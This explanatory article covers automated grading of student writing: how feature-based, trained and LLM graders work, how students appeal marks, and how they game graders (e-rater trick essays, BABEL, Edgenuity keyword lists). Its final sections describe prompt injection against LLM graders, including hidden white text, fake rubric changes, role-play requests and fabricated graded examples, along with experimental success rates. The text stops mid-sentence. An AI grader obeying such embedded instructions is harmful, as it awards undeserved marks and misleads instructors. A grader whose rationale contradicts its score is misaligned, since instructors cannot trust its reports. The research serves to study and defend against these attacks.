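# Students contesting AI-assigned grades and attempts by students to fool automated graders

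## How machines grade written answers, and how students game or contest them

Automated grading is the use of software of any kind to mark students' written work. *Towards Trustworthy AutoGrading of Short, Multi-lingual, Multi-type Answers* (Schneider, Richner and Riser, 2022) dates its beginnings to 1964, when an early system estimated the quality of an essay from thirty measurable properties of the text. All automated graders make mistakes. Some students try to exploit these mistakes by writing answers that earn undeserved marks, while others challenge marks they think are wrong. Knowing how the software produces a mark helps both groups, so schools, universities and testing agencies face a difficult choice about how much to tell students.

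The largest known uses are in state and commercial testing. New Jersey planned to have software score most of the writing on its new state tests in spring 2026, according to Government Technology's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests* (2026). The contractor expected about 25 percent of responses to go to human scorers. Software alone had already scored about 90 percent of the essays on the state's tests the year before. Texas has used automated engines to score most of its state-test essays since December 2023, according to The Austin Chronicle. A document from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organization behind the TOEFL English test, describes AI doing most of the scoring while people review a sample. TOEFL Resources, an independent site that quoted the document, took it to refer to the TOEFL. *Inside the Scorer*, a 2026 study of essay scoring,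 names the Duolingo English Test among the exams that already use language models to score writing.

Universities are more hesitant. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) describes them as exploring AI to relieve overworked markers. Individual instructors don't have to wait for a policy. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) notes that companies already sell "AI essay graders" with rubric scoring and feedback.

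### Three ways to build a grader

Suppose a science test asks why a metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one after both have spent the night in the same drawer. A student writes, "They're the same temperature. The metal one just pulls the warmth out of your fingers quicker." The answer is right, although it does not use the textbook word "conducts".

**Counted features.** A feature-based grader works from properties of the text that its designers chose in advance. For its own engine, ETS's *e-rater Scoring Engine* lists measures of vocabulary and word choice, the proportion of errors in grammar and usage, scores for organization and development, and credit for idiomatic phrasing. A statistical model combines these into one score. In the simplest case the combination is a weighted sum,

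$$\text{score} = w_0 + w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_n f_n$$

where each $f$ is a measurement, such as the number of words, and each $w$ is a weight. The designers choose weights that bring the sums as close as possible to the marks that people gave to a sample of essays.

Such a grader would count sixteen words, two sentences and no spelling mistakes in the spoon answer, note its plain vocabulary, and probably give it a low mark. If the pupil had written "different temperatures", the physics would be wrong, but the measurements would hardly change. ETS recommends e-rater only for essay-length tasks that test the quality of writing and not the correctness of claims. Even in those tasks, the features can be stand-ins for the skill being tested. In *AI-assisted Writing*, Hao (2026), a research director at ETS, calls them indirect indicators when the task is really about argument, because the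 software measures the prose and not the reasoning, though students who write clean, well-organized prose often reason well too.

**Training on marked answers.** Other graders learn which words matter from answers that people have already marked. One well-documented example ran at the University of Illinois in spring 2020, in an introductory programming course with about 600 students. Hsu, Li and colleagues, in *Attitudes Surrounding an Imperfect AI Autograder* (2021), describe how it worked. Students explained in plain English what a piece of code did, and the grader marked each explanation right or wrong. For each question, a statistical method called logistic regression had assigned weights, some of them negative, to single words and pairs of neighboring words in earlier students' answers. The grader added up the weights for a new answer and converted the total into a probability of being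 correct:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_j w_j x_j)}}$$

Here $x_j$ indicates whether word or pair $j$ occurs in the answer, $w_j$ is its weight and $b$ is a constant. An answer got the credit if its probability was above a threshold.

If nearly all the earlier correct answers said "conducts heat", then "pulls the warmth" counts for little, and a grader of this type may well mark the spoon answer wrong. This happened at Illinois, where an answer that said "largest variable" could lose credit because most people wrote "largest number". Some wrong answers also earned credit, because a "not" early in a sentence could reverse its meaning without changing the word pairs the grader rewarded.

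Newer trained graders use language models such as BERT, which turn a passage into numbers that reflect each word's context, so "pulls the warmth" can get numbers close to those for "conducts heat". Schneider and colleagues trained one on about 10 million teacher-marked answers in several languages and subjects, and it agreed with the teachers about 86.5 percent of the time. Many of these models accept only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, as Wang, Hua and colleagues (2026) explain in *Empirical Comparison of Encoder-Based Language Models and Feature-Based Supervised Machine Learning Approaches*. The end of a long essay may therefore be left out of the calculation unless the designers find a way around the limit.

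**A large language model with a rubric.** A large language model (LLM) has learned from enough text to follow written instructions, including instructions to grade. It needs no marked answers to the question at hand. It needs a prompt containing the question, the student's answer and usually a rubric, meaning the written criteria that say what earns marks and how many. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, also supplied a reference solution and grading guidelines, and asked for a score with a written rationale. They used a computer-vision exam that 570 students had taken and that two people had marked independently. The best LLM setup came within 1.64 points out of 35, on average, of the mean of the two human marks, while the two humans differed from each other by 2.61. (The comparison flatters the software a little, because averaging two markers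 cancels some of their noise.)

An LLM should have no trouble with the pupil's phrasing. Given a rubric with one mark for equal temperature and one for faster heat flow, it would most likely award both. The grading instructions are the weak point. When Habibullah and colleagues added a short "strict grader" preamble to the prompt, including the sentence "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly", 14 of 17 open-weights models (models that anyone can download and run) had an average error of 8 points or more. Three of them gave practically everyone zero. The commercial models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic became harsher but stayed usable on that exam. On a second exam, the same preamble improved seven of the 17, mostly because those models had been marking too generously before. A student's mark can therefore depend on a sentence that the student has never seen and that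 the instructor may have added without much thought. Sapkota and Murshed (2026) found a milder case in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*. Under their baseline instructions, LLMs sometimes deducted too many points and missed valid partial reasoning, and a more liberal instruction reduced the average error for every model family they tried.

The official answer seems to matter more than the rest of the rubric. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had LLMs grade answers to open questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Removing the detailed criteria but keeping the official answer made no measurable difference. Removing the official answer as well lowered the graders' reliability from 0.888 to 0.628, on a scale where 1 means they are interchangeable, and raised scores by about 7 percent of full marks. LLMs also wrote the answers in this experiment,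 so real students' phrasing might be harder to grade.

Lin also found no preference for longer answers, but the evidence on this conflicts. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) reports that three leading systems, tested on more than 750 psychology essays, gave higher marks for length, wide vocabulary and complex sentences. Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, found that models from the GPT and Llama families graded short, underdeveloped essays generously and longer essays with small language errors harshly. These studies used different models and prompts, but a plausible explanation is that style counts for less when there is an official answer. LLM graders are also vulnerable to prompt injection, which older types are not. The student's text goes into the same prompt as the instructions, so a student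 can include a command to the grader in it.

### The errors students report and the errors they don't

A false negative is a correct answer that gets no credit, as might happen to the pupil with the spoons. A false positive is an incorrect answer that gets credit. For example, "Metal conducts the cold into your hand faster than wood" might get credit because it has most of the right words.

Designers can usually reduce one type of error by accepting more of the other. The Illinois instructor thought false negatives did more harm and set the grader accordingly. It denied credit to 10 percent of correct answers and gave credit to 15 percent of incorrect ones. Schneider and colleagues use two thresholds and send answers that fall between them to the teacher. With a limit of 2 percent false positives and no false negatives, their software could grade only about 10 percent of answers by itself.

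Students at Illinois greatly overestimated how often their grader marked correct answers wrong. The 70 whom Hsu and colleagues surveyed or interviewed put the false negative rate at 48 percent on average, nearly five times the true figure, and the false positive rate at 17 percent. Of 22 interviewees, 19 had never considered that a wrong answer might get credit. Of the answers the grader marked wrong, 94 percent were wrong, so most complaints against a grader like this will fail, even if every student who complains is sincere.

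Self-interest explains part of the silence about false positives, as several interviewees recognized, but students also fail to notice them. Li, Hsu and colleagues, in *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?* (2023), gave students from the same course practice questions and had some marked "correct" or "incorrect" regardless of the answer. In interviews, students recognized the grader's error in 29 of 37 false negatives but only 16 of 50 false positives. In an online survey, where students had to press a button to report a mistake, the counts were 10 of 19 and 2 of 52. The survey counts depend on whether students bothered to report errors as well as whether they noticed them, since 17 of the 36 respondents admitted to leaving some unreported. Still, the gap was large in both settings. One reason the researchers saw was that students who had just been told they were right often skimmed or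 skipped the feedback.

An institution that relies on complaints to find its grader's errors will thus hear about undeserved zeros but almost nothing about undeserved credit. Finding undeserved credit requires checking answers that nobody has complained about.

### Adapting to the rubric, or gaming it

Gaming means shaping an answer to raise its mark without raising the quality that the mark should measure. A student who pads an essay because the software counts words is gaming the software. Adding evidence to an explanation because the rubric asks for it is not gaming, since the rubric's author wanted students to do that. Both students may have much the same motive, so a better way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether a knowledgeable reader, looking for what the question was meant to test, would also find the answer better.

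That test doesn't clearly settle whether some of what the Illinois students did was gaming. After each homework question the system displayed model answers, and four of the 22 interviewees tried to memorize these, or the keywords in them, in case the same or a similar question came up again. One student reported understanding the concept but memorizing anyway, to get the question over with on the exam. A reader would rightly give a memorized model answer full marks, but the question is meant to test whether the student can read code, and a recited answer is no evidence of that. This student probably memorized to avoid having a correct answer marked wrong, so "gaming" is a harsh word for it, though it would fit a classmate who gave the same answer without being able to read the code.

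### What openness gives to each side

*Transparency of procedure* means telling students how the grader works and how accurate it is. An accuracy figure helps students judge whether an appeal is worthwhile and gives almost no help to those trying to game the grader. Details of how the grader works can help students avoid mistakes, but can also help them game it. One Illinois interviewee believed that the grader required a minimum number of keywords and wrote long answers to include as many as possible. In fact, some words carried negative weights, and longer answers mostly scored lower. Knowing this would have ended the student's bad strategy but might also have suggested a better one. Nine of the interviewees asked for lessons in how to write for the grader, which both honest and dishonest students could want.

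*Transparency of criteria* means showing students the rubric or the correct answers. This is probably the most useful thing to have for an appeal, because the student can compare their answer with the standard and show where they match. If Lin is right that LLM graders rely mostly on the official answer, it is also what students most need to check an LLM's grading. Students who see a model answer before an exam can copy it. Releasing it afterward prevents that, but it can still help a student argue that a vague sentence meant the right thing all along, and it spoils the question for reuse.

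*Transparency of reasons* means telling a student why an answer received its mark. It turns "I deserved more" into a claim that someone can check, such as that the grader overlooked the second sentence. It helps students who game the grader most when they can make repeated attempts, since each explanation guides the next one. With LLMs, the written reason may not match the score. In two of the strict-preamble runs, which Habibullah and colleagues checked by hand, 20 and 43 percent of the submissions that scored zero came with a rationale that itemized partial credit. A student who saw such a rationale would have an excellent case for contesting the zero, but little basis for doing so without it.

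### Ways to challenge a mark

An appeal, broadly defined, is any request to have a mark reviewed. An institution upholds an appeal when it changes the mark, wholly or partly, as the student asked. The lightest form is an informal query by email or on a course forum. The Illinois lecturer invited students to report correct answers that the grader had rejected, so that staff could improve the grader. Seven interviewees there said that hearing other students' public complaints had raised their estimate of how often the grader failed.

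The next step is a regrade by a person, which Illinois students could request with a button. They did not know that staff regraded every exam answer the software had marked wrong, whether or not anyone appealed. Carnegie Mellon University's *Generative AI for Grading & Feedback* advises instructors to settle with teaching assistants in advance what the regrade policy will be and whether students can ask for a human grader directly. In New Jersey, the head of the largest teachers' union wants a person to check the writing of any student who fails the machine-scored sections, without the student having to request it.

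A formal appeal follows the institution's written procedure, typically with a deadline and stated grounds, and someone other than the original marker often decides it. It takes longer, and the student has to make a case rather than just voice a doubt.

Testing companies tend to offer a paid rescore instead. The fee discourages frivolous requests, and presumably some well-founded ones from people who can't afford it. Refunding the fee for successful requests reduces this problem, and Texas charges school districts only when a rescore doesn't raise the score. Under the rules in ETS's *Understanding TOEFL Scores*, test-takers have 30 days to buy a review of their Speaking or Writing score, while Reading and Listening scores are final. They can't request a review after asking ETS to send their scores to a university.

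## Essays written for the machine: from e-rater to current language models

Ellis Page, who developed the first essay-scoring software, knew that it measured only stand-ins for good writing. To judge diction, for example, a computer could count the words missing from a list of common ones, because writers with good diction tend to use more uncommon words. In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, the former MIT writing director Les Perelman (2020) compares this to assuming that someone with full bookshelves is well read. That is a good guess about most people, but someone can also buy books just to look well read.

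A grader of this kind can agree closely with human markers on ordinary essays but give very inaccurate scores when students deliberately include the features it counts. Measuring how inaccurate the scores become requires someone to write essays that exploit those features.

### ETS asks writers to fool e-rater

ETS collected essays written to fool e-rater, its feature-based engine, years before using it to score the Graduate Record Examinations (GRE), an admissions test for graduate school. For *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues recruited 27 writers, from undergraduates to linguistics professors and ETS writing specialists. Each writer received two GRE essay questions and a description of how e-rater worked, including the cue words it detected. For each question, the writers were to produce one essay that e-rater would score higher than it deserved and one that it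 would score lower, and to explain why they expected these results. Two trained readers, who did not know what each writer was attempting, marked the essays on the GRE's six-point scale, and the average of their marks served as the deserved score.

Not every writer completed the full set, so ETS received 63 essays. Of these, 30 were meant to score too high, 24 were meant to score too low, and nine came with no prediction. *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) reports the results.

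| Gap between e-rater and the readers, in the direction the writer wanted | Aimed too high (30 essays) | Aimed too low (24 essays) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points or more | 3 | 0 |
| 2 to 2.5 points | 5 | 3 |
| 1 to 1.5 points | 12 | 3 |
| Half a point | 6 | 4 |
| No such gap | 4 | 14 |

So 26 of the 30 attempts at an undeservedly high score worked, by ETS's count. Six of these are weak evidence, because whenever the two readers differed by one point their average fell on a half, which a whole-number score from e-rater could not match. That leaves 20 with a gap of a point or more. E-rater's ordinary imprecision probably explains few of them. In a companion study, about 1,700 prospective graduate students wrote GRE essays in the normal way, and e-rater came within a point of the human readers 93 percent of the time. With the trick essays it managed 65 percent. (None of these figures is an attack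 success rate, which would require an honest version of each essay for comparison.)

Writing a few paragraphs and repeating them several times worked best. Repeating one paragraph with a new first sentence, a few changed keywords and the other sentences in a different order also worked well. Subtler writers rambled or argued illogically but kept the relevant vocabulary and complex sentences. Getting e-rater to score a good essay too low was harder, presumably because it is difficult to write an excellent essay without producing the long, clean, varied prose that e-rater scored highly.

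Powers and colleagues warned that e-rater might not score writing accurately if used alone in high-stakes tests. ETS later added flags that send repetitive essays to human readers. Every writer in the experiment had received a description of e-rater, so the experiment can't show how much the description helped. A student might well try pasting the same paragraphs again without having read the description.

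### BABEL and the test makers' reply

In 2014 Perelman and three undergraduates at MIT and Harvard built the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language (BABEL) Generator, a program that wrote nonsense for automated graders to score. They met once a week and finished in four weeks. The program takes one to three keywords and returns an essay in more or less grammatical sentences full of long, rare words. An essay about theater that earned the top score from e-rater includes the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration."

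Four scoring engines gave BABEL essays high scores. Perelman tested e-rater by submitting 38 essays through ETS's paid practice site for the GRE. All of them scored at least 4 out of 6, and 16 scored 6. Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long, just under the site's limit. Perelman reached that length by shuffling together paragraphs from two BABEL essays. Mark Shermis, a strong advocate of automated scoring, had earlier put the 271-word Gettysburg Address through several early engines, and it got 2s and 3s.

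E-rater adds up weighted features, so an essay that makes no sense can still score well if it has enough rare words and paragraphs. Wendler and Bridgeman describe how ETS, which developed e-rater, compared GRE scoring models with and without two features that measured topic-specific vocabulary. Including them raised the correlation with a human reader from 0.79 to 0.80 on one type of essay and from 0.76 to 0.79 on the other. ETS left them out so that it could use the same model for every question, which removed most of the connection between an essay's score and its topic. This was sensible for essays written in good faith, but it helped students who had nothing to say about the topic, although separate filters did check for off-topic essays.

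ETS's researchers replied that people also read the essays in its high-stakes tests. If e-rater's score is far from the human one, another person marks the essay and ETS typically discards the machine's score. Perelman's practice site had no human reader, so the results don't show how BABEL's essays would score in a real GRE, where they would surely fail. How well a human reader protects against milder tricks depends on how the two scores are combined. Wendler and Bridgeman describe a rule under which e-rater is only a check and people alone determine the final mark. In 2020, ETS's website, as Perelman quotes it, instead described averaging the human and machine scores when they were close. A student who padded a decent essay enough to push e-rater's score slightly above the human one would gain nothing under the first rule and half the difference under the second.

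ETS also built a filter for BABEL essays. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, generated 106,239 of them for 100 questions from five writing tasks. E-rater's 2014 version gave most of them a 4 or a 5, and none set off its existing warnings. A 2016 version was stricter on three of the tasks but still scored the essays far too high. The researchers then used e-rater's own features to train a classifier to tell BABEL essays from real ones. It made no mistakes on 41,260 test essays. The two kinds were easy to separate because BABEL's vocabulary was so strange that its scores on one vocabulary feature did not overlap with those of real students. On a further 434,656 student essays, the classifier flagged fewer than 100, and human readers had already given all but one of those the lowest score or declared them unscorable.

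Perelman calls this a solution to a problem that does not exist, since no student could run BABEL in an exam. Cahill and colleagues agree that no student is likely to write anything like it, and they note that an essay mixing some nonsense with reasonable text would be harder to catch. They therefore tried a more general measure of whether the words in an essay belong together. Each word gets a list of numbers, or vector, derived from the contexts in which it appears in a large collection of news articles. The measure averages the similarity of all pairs of content words,

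$$C = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \frac{v_i \cdot v_j}{\lVert v_i \rVert \, \lVert v_j \rVert}$$

where $n$ is the number of content words and $v_i$ is the vector of word $i$. On an opinion task from a test of English, real essays averaged 0.132 and BABEL essays 0.093, with very little overlap. On a task that asks for a comparison of two sources, the figures were 0.103 and 0.093, and many real essays looked no more coherent than BABEL's. Unfortunately, that was also the task on which the 2016 e-rater still gave BABEL almost nothing but 5s.

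It is still unclear whether a student gains by borrowing some of BABEL's methods. Cahill and colleagues cite an ETS experiment that replaced up to 5 percent of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. Between 80 and 90 percent of the scores did not change. Perelman fairly objects that 5 percent is only ten words in a 200-word essay. But to replace many more, a student would have to memorize enough rare words and fit them in under time pressure, with no certainty of a higher score. Padding is easier, and the BABEL results suggest it is more likely to work.

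Perelman also complains that ETS's website told applicants that GRE writing scores mainly reflected critical thinking and analysis, although e-rater measured neither. Test-preparation companies knew the claim was wrong and could sell that knowledge to students with money. Perelman gives no figures for how much such coaching raises scores. E-rater's features were not secret, though. ETS researchers had published a description of them in 2006, and the BABEL team worked largely from it. Specialists and coaching firms could read that description, but an ordinary applicant would have had little reason to look for it.

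### Keyword lists on Edgenuity

The pupils who beat Edgenuity, an online learning platform that many American schools adopted during the pandemic, submitted content without form, the reverse of what BABEL did. In September 2020 The Verge reported on Lazare Simmons, a 12-year-old in Los Angeles who had scored 50 percent on his first history assignment. According to Fox Business' *Students outwit remote-learning algorithm to boost grades*, the mark appeared less than a second after Lazare submitted his answers, so his mother, Dana Simmons, realized that no teacher had read them.

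Lazare began writing two long sentences for each answer, followed by a list of anything that might be relevant. In an example quoted in Slashdot's *These students figured out their tests were graded by AI*, the list for a question about the advantages of Constantinople's location included "wealth, caravan, ship, India, China, Middle East". These answers earned full marks. Lazare "went from an F to an A+ without learning a thing", according to Dana Simmons, quoted in The Independent.

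Edgenuity's website explained that answers to certain questions got 0 percent if they contained none of the expected keywords and 100 percent if they contained at least one, according to Techdirt's *Students, Parents Figure Out School Is Using AI To Grade Exams*. The Illinois student who wrote long answers to fit in more keywords would have done well under this rule. Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system* reports that pasting the question into the answer box could also earn a perfect score. This presumably worked because questions tend to contain some of the expected keywords.

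Nobody measured how often the trick worked. One student told The Verge that it had earned full credit "pretty much every time" for a whole semester, and another, who used it only when "completely clueless", said it worked more often than not. Students who tried it without success had less reason to talk to a reporter. Short answers were also a small part of the assigned work. Still, more than 20,000 American schools were using the platform, and a grader that gives full marks for one keyword will almost certainly reward a long list of them.

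The education blog Curmudgucation (2020) reports Edgenuity's reply that its algorithms were not meant to "supplant" grading by teachers. If so, the family could have cited the instant mark as a good reason for a teacher to look at the original answers. Adding keywords was quicker and worked on all the later assignments too. Hiding the rule would not have helped Edgenuity much, because the speed of the mark had already revealed it and any pupil could test the guess on the next question.

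### Memorized templates in language tests

Some people taking language tests memorize an all-purpose essay or speech with gaps before the exam, then fill the gaps with words from the question. The result is coherent and mostly correct, so a BABEL filter won't flag it, but much of the English isn't the test taker's own.

Wendler and Bridgeman report that e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a standard deviation higher than human readers did. The gap did not appear for other Asian countries or for Taiwan. ETS researchers whom Perelman quotes suggested that the cause might be coaching schools that had students memorize large chunks of text, which a person might recognize and mark down but e-rater would reward for its grammar and structure. Other ETS research pointed to e-rater's leniency toward grammatical errors and the higher scores it gave long essays. A 2018 ETS report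 quoted in TOEFL Resources' *TOEFL Gangnam Style Part Four* supports the coaching explanation. Human raters in that report found that such "shell text" was common in GRE essays from China. Both explanations could be true, since a memorized passage also makes an essay longer.

Universities and immigration authorities accept Pearson's PTE Academic test as proof of English. Pearson's software was already looking for templates, and the company has since added more human reviewers. From November 2024, according to the migration agency Western Overseas' *LATEST UPDATE*, human experts also reviewed the content of answers to two speaking tasks, mainly to check that the words sounded like the speaker's own. In July 2025 Pearson (2025) announced that, from August 7, people would work alongside the software to detect "copied or unoriginal responses". According to Pearson's *PTE changes 2025*, software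 and a person now both score the content of answers to seven of the 22 question types, including the essay, using the same published rating scales. If their scores differ, a second person decides. Software alone still scores pronunciation and fluency.

Human markers have an advantage here that doesn't depend on understanding the text. They read many answers to the same task, so they can notice a template that would look fine in a single essay. Perelman recalls that decades ago, readers at Brooklyn College came across a batch of papers that used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph after paragraph. Software could also compare essays this way if its designers included the comparison.

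Pearson says test takers who give genuine responses won't notice a difference. That is probably true for most, but every language course teaches set phrases, and some honest candidates will sound rehearsed because they are nervous or have practiced a lot. Pearson gave no figures in its announcement on how many answers the new markers reject or how often they are right.

### What current language models reward

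Large language models don't add up a fixed list of features, and they would probably recognize a BABEL essay as nonsense, but they may still favor the features BABEL used. The Cambridge-led study of psychology essays, reported in full in OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment* (2026), provides some of the best recent evidence because it used real coursework and exam essays with official marks. The 761 essays came from 125 student volunteers at three British universities. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then the latest generally available models in their families, marked the essays. The researchers tried 27 versions of the prompt, which differed in how much of the rubric they included, what information they included about the usual spread of marks, and whether the model judged the essay as a whole or step by step. They kept the best version for each model and combined the three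 models' marks into a weighted average.

This combined mark fell in the same degree class as the human mark for 63 percent of the essays from Cambridge, 53 percent from Nottingham and 35 percent from Manchester Metropolitan. Scottish Legal News' *AI grading risks 'homogenised' university marking, Cambridge study warns* puts the match at "around half the time", which is right if each university counts equally. But Manchester Metropolitan, where the match was lowest, supplied 456 of the essays, so the share across all essays was about 44 percent. Human markers often disagree too, and at Cambridge the models came close to the level of agreement expected between two people.

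The models also pulled marks toward the middle. An essay that a person had marked at 75 out of 100 came out several points lower on average, and one marked at 50 came out several points higher. Some of this would happen with any second marker, because the highest-marked essays include some that the first marker overrated, and the lowest-marked include some that the first marker underrated. But a second human marker would normally use about as wide a range of marks as the first, while the models' range was only 0.47 to 0.82 times as wide as the human one. Instructions to correct for this did not eliminate it. E-rater also pulled marks toward the middle when ETS was testing it for the GRE. Weak students would therefore gain a few marks from an LLM without tricking it, and the students with good grounds for an appeal would mostly be strong ones.

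For gaming, the important result is that the models tended to give higher marks to essays that were longer, used a wider vocabulary or had more complex sentences. This tendency was small but statistically significant, and it was almost absent from the human marks. The use of connecting words and ideas showed the same pattern. Vocabulary had the largest effect, which was small to medium and stronger in Gemini's and Claude's marks than in GPT's.

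The study doesn't show that students can raise their marks by padding their essays and using a thesaurus, because it compared essays by different students, not rewritten versions of the same essay. Longer essays may have discussed more experiments, for instance, and the models may have given credit for each one. A student who added 300 words without adding an experiment would then gain nothing. The human marks are evidence against the idea that essays with a richer vocabulary were simply better, since the human markers should then have preferred them too. But the models might still have been responding to something that tends to accompany a rich vocabulary and that human markers care less about.

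Anyone who knew e-rater's weights could work out which changes to an essay would raise its score, but finding this out for an LLM requires an experiment. Researchers would take real essays, swap in rarer words or add padding without changing the argument, and have people confirm that the essays were no better. The attack success rate would be the share that then got a higher mark from the model. The OpRaise models would suit such a test well. When 100 essays were marked repeatedly over five days, Gemini gave identical marks 99 percent of the time and Claude 98 percent, so even a small rise after rewriting would probably reflect the changes rather than random variation. GPT was less consistent, at 84 percent.

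The small correlations suggest that modest rewording would raise scores modestly at best, in line with ETS's synonym experiment. They are a poor guide to the effects of extreme rewriting, which can make an essay very unlike any in the sample, as BABEL did with e-rater. They also come from essays with no single right answer, and style may matter less when there is one, as in Lin's experiment.

A drawback of consistent marking is that it makes a grader easier to practice on. Perelman had to pay for access to e-rater, but students can use commercial LLMs at home, and many already ask them for feedback on their essays. They don't need the model their university uses, since the marks from the three models in OpRaise were closer to each other than to the human markers' marks. A student could keep revising an essay until a chatbot raised its mark, without learning which features matter or using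 hidden instructions. The student might not be able to tell which revisions improved the essay and which only raised its mark.

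## Hidden instructions to the grader: two experiments of 2026

Lazare Simmons and the BABEL team had to work out which features the software counted before they could supply them. A student graded by an LLM can instead write instructions to the grader into the answer, a technique called prompt injection that takes very little skill. *When AI Is Fooled* (Milani et al., 2025) considers a version in which a student pastes a paragraph into the exam document and colors it white. The teacher sees a blank patch, but the words are still in the file that the teacher uploads to a chatbot.

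Two American studies from the first half of 2026 seem to disagree about how well injecting hidden instructions works. *This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, found that injections barely changed the marks given by most leading models. *Important You should give me full credits!* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026), a study from Michigan State University, found that injections raised the mark 56.9 percent of the time. The two teams tested different models on different kinds of work, used different attacks, and measured different outcomes.

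### Why a grader can take an answer for an order

An LLM grader receives the instructor's instructions and the student's answer in one prompt. The software may mark where the answer begins and ends, but those marks are also text, and the model has no separate input for commands. Suppose the pupil with the spoons had added a sentence saying that the teacher had changed the rubric. A human grader would see at once that the pupil wrote it, but an LLM has only the sentence's wording and position to go by, and either can mislead it.

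Training a model to follow instructions seems to be part of what makes it vulnerable. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *GradingAttack*, added a short role-play request to grading prompts for seven small open-weights models. It got the result it asked for from the basic version of Qwen2.5-7B between 0.3 and 8 percent of the time, depending on the set of questions. With the version of the same model that its developer had trained to follow instructions, the range was 53 to 81 percent. (A basic model may also fail to produce a usable grade at all, which would make it look more resistant than it is.)

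An older experiment traced one cause in detail. Yamamura and Ganguli (2024), in *Fooling LLM graders into giving better grades*, had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weights model, grade school essays, and recorded the activity in one of its middle layers at the end of the prompt. They then trained a simple formula to predict the score from that activity:

$$\hat{p} = \text{softmax}(Wx + b)$$

Here $x$ is a list of 4,096 activity values, $W$ and $b$ are fitted weights, and $\hat{p}$ gives a probability for each possible score. The predictions correlated with the final scores at 0.8 to 0.9, although the prompt required the model to write an analysis before giving a score. The mark was therefore largely set before the model began the analysis. This is a problem for students appealing on the basis of the written reasons, because those reasons may partly justify a mark that was already set.

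Next, the researchers had a program search, token by token, for a short string that would push the activity toward the pattern for a top score. The resulting strings were mostly broken English. They raised marks on essays and grading prompts not used in the search. The best string also worked on other companies' models, including Google's Gemini 1.5, though it tended to work less well on larger models. It sometimes lowered the marks of essays that had already scored low.

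All three strings they kept had the same ordinary word near the beginning. Chat software inserts that word to show where the human side of a conversation starts, so the model apparently treated what followed as coming from the person giving it instructions, not from the essay's author. When Yamamura and Ganguli retrained Llama with a special symbol in place of the word, the strings lost most of their effect. This fix works well against these particular strings, but it doesn't protect against a plain English sentence that sounds as if the teacher wrote it.

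### What an injection can contain

The simplest injections order the grader to award full marks. Others make a false claim about the task, for example that the rubric has changed, that any answer now counts as correct, or that the question was a much easier one. Some ask the grader to play a lenient teacher. A less obvious kind consists only of made-up examples of graded answers in which poor work gets full marks. It works because many real grading prompts also include examples to show the model how strict to be.

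Optimized strings like Yamamura and Ganguli's are harder to produce, because the search needs access to the model's internal calculations. Students don't have that access for a commercial grader, although they could borrow a string that someone had found with an open model. They wouldn't gain much by it, since strings of this type succeeded 15 to 28 percent of the time on average in *GradingAttack*, depending on the questions, compared with 38 to 49 percent for the plain role-play request.

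Those figures probably overstate what a student could do, because the role-play request was placed after the entire grading prompt, where no student can write. In one comparison, on problems from China's college entrance exam, the request succeeded 49 percent of the time in that position, 30 percent when placed directly after the student's answer, and 15 percent when placed directly before it. In addition, most of the answers came from LLMs standing in for students.

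One kind of injection requires access to the rubric, because the student goes through it point by point and declares that the answer meets each criterion. Without the rubric, a student can only make general claims.

### The Wharton experiment: long papers and leading models

Wanjura and colleagues used 144 papers. Half came from a University of Michigan collection of papers by advanced students in English, biology, psychology and political science, and half were research papers, which were much longer. The graders were Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 at two settings for how much it reasons before answering, and the older and smaller GPT-4o mini. Each gave 0, 1 or 2 points on five criteria, such as structure and use of evidence, for a total out of 10. The grading instructions steered scores toward the middle of the scale to leave room for them to rise.

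Each model graded each paper ten times under each of seven conditions. One was a control without any injection. The other six placed one of two injections, a single sentence or a long paragraph claiming absolute authority, at the beginning, middle or end of the paper. This is a strong design because random variation in the marks mostly cancels out over 1,440 gradings per condition, and the control shows what the same papers earn without an injection.

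On the leading models, injections raised scores by 2.6 percentage points on average, while GPT-4o mini's scores rose by nearly 20. Gemini 3 Pro was the exception among the leading models. Its scores for the long research papers rose by more than 10 percentage points when the injection was at the beginning or in the middle, but an injection at the end had no effect. GPT-4o mini was instead most affected by long injections at the end, so a student would need to know which model was grading to know where to put one.

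The leading models mentioned the injections in only 1.4 percent of trials. Claude Opus 4.5, which resisted them about as well as any, did so in 0.1 percent. An instructor who reads the comments on a paper will therefore see no sign of most attempts, whether they worked or not. This may be partly because the long injection told the grader not to mention it. Models mentioned the long version in 0.6 percent of trials and the short one in 2.3 percent.

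### The Michigan State experiment: short answers and smaller models

Li, Filippov and colleagues tried to reproduce the conditions of an exam, where a student submits one answer without knowing the rubric, the prompt or the model. They collected 100 real student answers to each of 30 questions in artificial intelligence, short essays, chemistry and earth science. The graders were GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two small open-weights models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. The same injections had to work for every question.

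There were three types of attack. The team wrote five short injections by hand, had an LLM write and refine others automatically, and assembled a block of 32 fabricated grading examples. They measured the result in two ways. If $f(a_i)$ is the mark for an answer, $f(a_i')$ is the mark for the same answer with an injection, and $R_i$ is the range of possible marks, then

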